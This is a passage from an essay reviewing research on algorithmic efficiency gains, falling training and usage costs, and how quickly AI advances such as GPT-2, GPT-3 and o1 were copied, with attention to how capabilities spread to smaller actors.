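Gundlach's team ran experiments to find where the gains had come from. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, suggested a total gain of 21.7 times. Comparing the complete modern transformer directly with the LSTM showed a gain of only 7.9 times, so the improvements must overlap. The team then included other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. This raised the total to about 76 times, which is still roughly 290 times too small to explain the figure of 22,000.

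They think the missing gains appear only at larger scales, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If the trend they measured continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023, even an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

The other scale-dependent change concerns how to divide compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any increase on a bigger network. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. According to the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP who followed the 2020 advice would train a network of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. A developer who followed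 the 2022 advice would train one of about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. By following the 2022 advice, a developer could match the larger network's performance with 3.7 times less compute. The advice is simple enough to pass on in a sentence, but it would save a small developer with 10^18 FLOP only about 7 per cent of their compute.

All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the whole period's algorithmic progress might have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement the team would expect over ten years.

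The evidence for this pattern is thin at large scales. The largest network in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has nearly 100,000 times as many. The curves stop at around 10^18 FLOP, so the team extended them by a factor of more than 10,000 to reach 2023 compute levels. To test how sensitive the result was, they made the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller while holding the curves in place at 10^16 FLOP. The estimated total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

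The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. They mention that people long thought an older optimiser was much worse for transformers than the usual one, until somebody found settings that made it nearly as good.

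### Gains that small computers also get

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort advances into those that help about equally at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. The first group includes rotary embeddings, which mark word order, and FlashAttention, which calculates attention with less memory traffic. They put the transformer in the second group and estimate from its original translation results that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50.

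They tested some of these advances by training small language models of two sizes. The techniques they expected to work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The techniques they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse, but the larger model performed about as well with them as without them. This fits their theory, but the experiment only showed a disadvantage disappearing. It was too small to show the large benefits the theory predicts at greater scale.

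The two teams also disagree about whether the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs, one of the most widely used techniques in the field, depends on scale. Sanderson and colleagues say the designs save a factor of about 7 and help mainly in very large models, while Gundlach's team assumes a factor of 2 at every size.

Neither team experimented with the training data, which may matter more to a small developer than the model's design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the publicly known model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public datasets from each of those years. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which gave noisy results, but the difference between the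 two factors is large.

A small group can get most of that 12-fold saving by downloading a filtered dataset. The saving might even shrink on larger computers, because a bigger network has more capacity to spare for mediocre text. However, the dataset spread because people published it, and producing it took a great deal of collecting and filtering, so it is closer to Hanson's accumulated content than to a short insight.

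Patel and Han also think a figure like 3.7 leaves out the main benefit of better models. Many innovations were valuable because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, running out of memory or taking far too long. A developer with eight GPUs never runs into most of these problems, so it gains nothing from the solutions.

### What separates the best models from the rest

Small experiments can't establish how much compute contributed to the models people actually use. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson studied 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using the equation

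ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score and C is its training compute. Ten times as much compute would take a model from a score of 50 per cent to about 69. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder covers everything peculiar to one model.

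Models from the last period did better than equally large models from the first, by about as much as if the earlier models had used 7.5 times the compute. But the compute behind the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same time. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. So a group has a much better chance of matching last year's models than this year's, which is a safety concern if last year's models were already dangerous.

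Some of that efficiency depends on larger models, though. Microsoft, which has the highest estimated efficiency of any company in the study, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. The equation counts only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute others used on the larger ones.

The estimate for the frontier also depends on which models start and end the comparison. The early one is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 some months before. The late one is GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model that the study finds inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Both choices increase the share of the improvement attributed to compute. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so the figure used for it is an outside estimate.

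### Anthropic's claim that algorithms dominated

Jared Kaplan, who helped write the 2020 advice on network size and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

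This is hard to reconcile with a study that attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the gains to compute. One reason for the difference is that the study's data end in March 2025. Anthropic's pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any further training, stayed at 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025. By the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026, it had fallen to 0.237. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a similar change at OpenAI, where an equivalent measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

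Such a fall could have causes other than better algorithms. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, larger training runs explain part of OpenAI's results. The timing fits this explanation well, but outsiders can't tell how large that part is without the compute figures for each model.

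Post-training explains more of the conflict. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet according to 机器之心 they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly identical losses, but reinforcement learning helped o1 reach 142.5, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137.

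Mertens and colleagues use GPT-4.5 to represent the recent frontier. If they had used o1, which came out about two months earlier, they would probably have attributed a smaller share of progress to compute. Progress also sped up after o1 appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best scores on its capability index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Reasoning models take a lot more compute to run, however, so part of the need for compute moved from the developer to whoever uses the model.

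The two sides also count compute differently. Mertens and colleagues calculate it from a model's parameters and the tokens in its training data, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning. If a company doubled its spending on reinforcement learning, the resulting improvement would be counted as skill in their equation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that its figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning.

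Companies' measurements of algorithmic progress may also overstate what a small developer would gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The company would report a gain of about 3.3. But with the 10^25 FLOP that the company used in 2025, the new algorithms might only match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and their compute doesn't grow much in that time. The company's figure could overstate the gain far more for a developer with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

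The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design gives a constant saving over transformers. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

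Kaplan's statement is therefore a better guide to the frontier in 2026 than a study of models from 2022 to early 2025. It still calls for some caution, because Anthropic was arguing at the time that compute is a poor measure for regulators to rely on. The statement also covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the largest, such as Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

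This does not show that small computers are enough. Performing 10^26 operations would still take ten high-end GPUs centuries. Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Anthropic may have trained its models with less compute than outsiders assumed, but it used very large computers to work out how.

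### What it costs to find an improvement

An algorithm that pays off only on a large computer could still be discovered on a small one. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a data-centre GPU from 2022. A limit on total operations, set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. The table shows how long eight H100s running at full speed would take to repeat the experiments in four of the papers. Real experiments never run at full speed, so the actual times would be longer.

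| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 83 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 22 hours |

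A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test. They perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that the answer is the same without training a whole model. Some still required many chips. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many processors, took a negligible number of operations, but its inventors used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

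The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, so finding something that works may take many times more compute than it shows. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s. But the growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had available, and Barnett expects they would manage with less if they had to.

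The most important omission may be the computing power needed to confirm that an idea works at scale. The 2020 advice on network size was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. DeepMind's researchers corrected it by training more than 400 models, some with over ten billion parameters. A student with eight GPUs could have suggested the same correction but couldn't have shown that it was right. An idea that makes a small model slightly worse and a large one much better is even harder to find without a large computer, since anyone who tried it on a small model would probably give up.

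This protects the world only from algorithms that need large computers. If Byrnes is right that a learner can reach human-level ability on a gaming card, its inventor could see it work without a large computer.

### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

The Muon optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into changes to the network, is a recent example of a cheap discovery that is now used in very large models. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 during a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. Contestants use one machine with eight H100s, and the first program took about 45 minutes. At $25 an hour, the rate for training Karpathy's nanochat, each attempt costs less than $20.

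Most of a network's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and so are the changes an optimiser makes to them. Such a change usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so training mostly follows the strong ones. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. It first scales the matrix so that no direction has a strength s above 1, then applies a calculation to the whole matrix five times that replaces each s with

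3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

After five rounds, directions that started at 1 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7. The calculation takes about a dozen lines of code. Muon improved the contest record by a factor of about 1.35 when Jordan's group introduced it.

In early 2025 Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimiser, to train language models to the same level. The company first had to add a mechanism that keeps parameters from growing too large and adjust the step size for matrices of different shapes. It then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, more than 8,000 times as many as the model in the contest. Training at that size created a new problem, because some of the scores inside the attention calculation grew large enough to risk ruining the run. Moonshot solved it by shrinking the parameters that produce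 queries and keys whenever the scores passed a limit.

A few people with one rented machine found the idea, but Moonshot, a company with a very large cluster, had to test whether it worked at scale and fix what didn't. This supports the view that algorithmic gains depend on large computers, but only partly, because Moonshot published its fixes too.

It isn't clear that Muon's advantage grows with scale. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared optimisers after carefully tuning each one. They found that Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. They suspect that many earlier comparisons used badly tuned versions of AdamW. If the decline continues in larger models, Muon is an advance that helps small developers most.

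The contest is also a biased sample of research done with little compute. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* points out that the contest's public record contains only successful ideas, and that results from a 124-million-parameter model may not carry over to frontier models. Many other tricks that speed up the contest model may be useless to a company like Moonshot.

### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

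Some small models have done well without being scaled up. ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 41 per cent on a public set from the first version of ARC-AGI, then 32 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it on hidden puzzles.

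Sapient had attributed the model's performance to a brain-inspired design in which one part of the network works slowly and another quickly. When the foundation replaced parts of the system to test this, an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Much more of the gain came from a loop that repeatedly feeds the model's answer back in to refine it, which the original paper had hardly discussed. A single revision raised the score by 13 percentage points.

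The foundation also found that the model had learned much less about puzzles in general than its score suggested. Its training material included the worked examples from the puzzles in the test, along with hundreds of rotated and recoloured copies. When the foundation trained it on these alone, it still scored 31 per cent. Most of its ability therefore came from practising on the test puzzles, and it couldn't attempt a new one without further training.

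In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design to a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. This Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 per cent on the harder second version, beating several large language models of the time. Training took about three days on four H100s.

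These results are evidence that a small change in method can replace a lot of compute. A short loop let a network with 7 million parameters beat models tens of thousands of times its size, but only on one kind of puzzle, using training material made specially for it. Any other task would require new material and retraining. Large language models get their breadth from vast amounts of varied text, which takes a lot of compute to process. Byrnes's learner would have to use as little compute as the Tiny Recursive Model while being as broad as a language model, and none of the small systems so far has come close to that.

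## How falling costs widen the set of actors

An algorithm that only the largest developers can use at first may later reach everyone else, because the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these examples to explain how falling costs affect rich and poor developers.

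### Access and performance

Better hardware lets a developer buy more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from those operations. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model.

Suppose a large developer spends $100 million on each training run, a medium-sized company $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000, and the cost of training a given model falls tenfold a year. An ability that would cost $1 billion today comes within the large developer's reach in one year, the company's in three and the hobbyist's in five. By then the large developer can train a model that would cost $10 trillion with today's methods and hardware, so the hobbyist is still far behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will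 usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, and that the ability will then spread. The leaders lose their advantage only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement.

When an algorithm's gains grow with compute, as the transformer's did, both effects still apply, but the lead of the richest developers widens.

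### Three-fold or sixty-fold a year

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which is also the source of the 22,000-fold estimate. They found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, so it fell 2.7-fold a year (confidence interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

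Anson Ho and a different group of colleagues published a higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. They put models that had taken different tests on one scale of capability, then used the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithm. Once k is known, a rise in b converts into an equivalent amount of compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, give the result as about 6-fold a year.

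The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, Scher measured the yearly fall in the least training compute that any model had used to reach it. The weighted average across scores was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

These estimates differ partly because they count different improvements. The 2024 paper measured only how well models predict text after pretraining. Scher used scores on practical tasks, so his figure also includes improvements in post-training.

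Scher also measured how fast followers catch up, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The December 2025 estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because real followers will use whatever models they can get. Including them is right if the question is how dangerous AI spreads, but the low cost then depends on somebody having already built the larger model and given others access to it.

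The rest of the difference may be noise. Scher's method picks the model that used the least compute at each score, so a single underestimate of a model's compute can set the trend. The trend can also start from a model that used unusually large amounts of compute for its score. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to pass a score of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with an estimated tenth of the compute, although algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. His rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. Ho's team tried nearly the same method in an appendix, got rates from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10-fold, and called it quite unreliable. But their preferred method has a weakness too, since it estimates k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family.

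Later models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and many are reasoning models, whose higher running costs Scher's measure leaves out. Scher doesn't fully trust his headline figure, and his overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic who had called the method unreliable predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. For a follower with good models to learn from, 10-fold to 20-fold therefore seems more likely than either extreme. A developer without them should expect something closer to 3-fold or 6-fold.

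### From $100 million to $100,000

A training run that costs $100 million must become 1,000 times cheaper before a small company or a university department can do it for $100,000. If the compute required falls by a factor r each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, this takes

ln(1,000) / ln(1.3 × r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Combined with hardware | Cost after two years | Time to reach $100,000 |
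|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | $6.6 million | 5.1 years |
| 6-fold | 7.8-fold | $1.6 million | 3.4 years |
| 60-fold | 78-fold | $16,000 | 1.6 years |

At Scher's overall estimate of 20-fold savings a year, a $100 million model comes within reach of thousands of groups in 2.1 years. Estimates of the annual rate differ twentyfold, but the delay varies by only a factor of about three because the savings compound. Even at the slowest rate, it takes about five years, without anyone discovering a new kind of learner.

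The delay is still useful because, during those years, the large developer can find out what its model can do, governments can respond, and others can prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues think the success of any defence depends on how long this period lasts.

A learning algorithm that suddenly cut the cost of training 1,000-fold would remove the delay before more actors could afford a given model. The $100 million run would cost $100,000 on the day the method became public, though newcomers would still need time to understand the method and get it working. That same day, a developer with $100 million could train a model that would have cost $100 billion the day before, if the algorithm's advantage held at that scale. The largest developers might therefore still have the most capable model, but they would have had no time to study a weaker one before others could build it.

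### A forecast from 2024

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected from the trends of the time that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. He also expected frontier training runs to use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Falling costs would make existing capabilities widely available, but only a few very rich companies could afford the compute to train frontier models.

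Costs have so far fallen at least as fast as the first projection, a factor of 1,000 in five years, or about fourfold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, which did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, at $5.6 million. That is an 18-fold fall in 21 months, compared with about 11-fold at Scharre's rate. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments and the GPT-4 figure is only a report. Scher's data also show a rapid fall in the compute needed to reach a score of 20, just below GPT-4's. It fell 8.6-fold a year between GPT-4's release and July 2025.

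The projection for the frontier is harder to judge because the projected date hasn't arrived. A thousand times GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. Spending has grown much faster than the size of those runs suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of the money evidently goes to things other than one enormous training run, such as experiments and serving customers. So the frontier has become as expensive as Scharre's argument requires, even though individual runs are still far smaller than he projected.

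### The price of using a model

The price of using a model, which is separate from the cost of training one, is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

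The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A falling price may therefore partly reflect shrinking profit margins, or investors covering a company's losses, rather than a better algorithm. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes and found that prices at the frontier fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but only about 3-fold after using openly available models to limit the effect of competition and subtracting the gains from cheaper hardware.

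Training costs and running costs can move in opposite directions. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, but it was more expensive to run on the same tests because it wrote much longer answers.

Someone who pays to use a company's model also has less freedom than someone who trains one, because the company can add safeguards, watch for misuse and close the account. Low running costs spread danger most directly when a model's weights are public, since anyone can then remove the safeguards and pay only to run the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Jobs that need many copies of a model or very long reasoning are getting cheaper too. Genewein and colleagues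 calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

### Dearer chips and data

Hardware may not keep getting cheaper. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (爱范儿, September 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that chips, electricity and data centres were becoming more expensive, and that the electricians who build data centres were harder to hire. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so small buyers have to compete with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter.

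If compute stopped getting cheaper, or even became more expensive, the spread of AI would be delayed less than one might expect. At today's compute prices, the three times in the table would rise from 5.1, 3.4 and 1.6 years to 6.3, 3.9 and 1.7. If prices rose by 30 per cent every year, the times would be 8.3, 4.5 and 1.8 years. Expensive chips make a large difference only if algorithms improve slowly, and would make almost none if algorithms suddenly improved 1,000-fold.

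Data could stay expensive even as compute costs fall, because using compute more efficiently doesn't make it cheaper to hire experts or license books. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute and $20 million on data. If the compute becomes 1,000 times cheaper and the data doesn't, the total falls only to $20.1 million, which few small groups could pay. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026, and they note that one company's control of good data could reduce the access effect. But they also point out that better algorithms often need less data. A follower can also avoid much of the expense if somebody publishes a dataset or offers a model to learn from, so data would be the strongest barrier for a follower that had neither.

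### When being second is dangerous enough

The leaders' growing budgets don't stop others from reaching a fixed capability, but they can keep the leaders ahead, and for some kinds of harm only relative capability matters. In cybersecurity, a company with the best model can find and fix flaws in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them. An attacker with a two-year-old capability would then find fewer targets, if people install the fixes. Genewein and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders may both need the newest models to compete, so the price of an effective attack could stay high even as any particular model becomes much cheaper.

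Biological weapons are a harder case. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would be no less dangerous if a better model existed elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some specialised models have also needed little compute, such as AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Against such harm, the leaders' advantage helps only if they use it to prepare vaccines, detection and other defences before the older capability becomes cheap.

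## How quickly others copy or rediscover an advance

A group that can afford a training run also has to know how to do it, so slow copying could delay the spread of AI even as costs fall. In five well-known cases, the first credible copy of the advance took between four months and two years.

| Original | What its developer published | First credible copy | Who made it | Cost of the copy | Remaining gap |
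|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | The method, but no program or weights | May 2018 (7 months) | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | Unknown, but it beat top professionals |
| AlphaZero (chess), December 2017 | The method, but no weights | May 2019 (17 months) | Volunteers | Donated computer time | Probably none |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | The method and a small version | August 2019 (6 months) | Two master's students | About $50,000 of compute | Small on most tests |
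| GPT-3, May 2020 | The method, but no weights | May 2022 (23 months) | Meta | About $6 million of compute, including experiments | Small |
| o1, September 2024 | Results and a vague description | January 2025 (4 months) | DeepSeek | $294,000, plus $5.6 million for the base model | None in mathematics, some in science |

### Game players

Soon after DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote a free version called Leela Zero. He estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to run training games on their computers. Facebook, which had enough GPUs of its own, reproduced the work much faster. A sister project, Leela Chess Zero, also used volunteers' computers, and in May 2019 its program won a match against a newer version of Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

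The training soon became far cheaper. In 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo, which overtook Facebook's Go program after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the compute Facebook had used. At $3 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price then, the cost of training a superhuman Go program had fallen from about $2 million to $40,000 in little more than a year. Some of Wu's improvements work only for Go, but many are general.

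### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Six months later, two students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they took the published code for a similar model, changed its training objective and kept nearly all its settings. Google donated the compute. OpenAI hadn't said exactly how it cleaned its data, and the students tried and failed to get more details from its researchers. They made their own choices and still got similar results on most datasets.

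Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to copy GPT-2 a little earlier and had more trouble. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he complains that Google's documentation was so confusing that he often couldn't tell which instructions applied. In *Addendum* he admits that he let his test material mix with his training data and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. An inexperienced team may therefore not know whether its copy works, and outsiders should be wary of early announcements of success.

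GPT-2 is now very cheap to reproduce. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Karpathy retrained the smallest version. Two months later he trained a full-size one for $672.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and copying it took almost two years. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, examines nine similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the totals to about $49 million and $6 million. Others had calculated a minimum of $4.6 million for OpenAI's final run.

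Cottier ranks access to compute as the main barrier to replicating GPT-3, followed by access to experienced engineers. Data and algorithmic insights weren't serious obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and developers had published most of the insights. He was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly produced a comparable model on its own in the first two years. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

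Money could also make up for a lack of skill. Cottier thinks that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3, but that a team with $10 million could make more mistakes and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. A learner that was cheap to train would give small groups the same advantage, because they could afford many failed attempts.

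### Reasoning models

When OpenAI introduced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more training and more time to reason. It didn't publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, the first version of o1. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000.

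After DeepSeek published R1's method and weights, much cheaper projects followed. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley spent less than $30 using the method to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to check its own work on a number puzzle, though they did not reproduce R1's broad ability. In February 2025 another Berkeley team started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. After about $4,500 of reinforcement learning, the model scored about as well as o1-preview on a difficult mathematics competition.

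### Publication, borrowed outputs and news

The game-playing systems and GPT-2 are the best evidence that publication speeds up copying. The teams that copied them had detailed descriptions of the methods and didn't need the original systems' outputs. Leela and KataGo learned from games they played themselves, and the Brown students trained their model on web pages. Most of the delay after publication came from gathering enough compute.

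Training on another model's outputs can be faster still. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers collected step-by-step answers to 1,000 questions from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train an open model from Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and cost less than $50. The resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on competition mathematics, but scored about 60 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions where o1-preview scored 73. The first team to discover a new kind of learner would have no such model to train on, but later teams might be able to train their own models on the first team's outputs.

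People disagree about whether DeepSeek also benefited from training on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had evidence of such training. DeepSeek denied doing it deliberately but acknowledged that its web data might contain some of those outputs. They could have improved DeepSeek's base model, but they don't explain R1-Zero's reasoning well, because it developed without worked examples and OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning.

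Even the news that a method works can help others copy it. Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up the spread of similar models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger ones would improve. He estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling, another developer would have taken about six months to find either result, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

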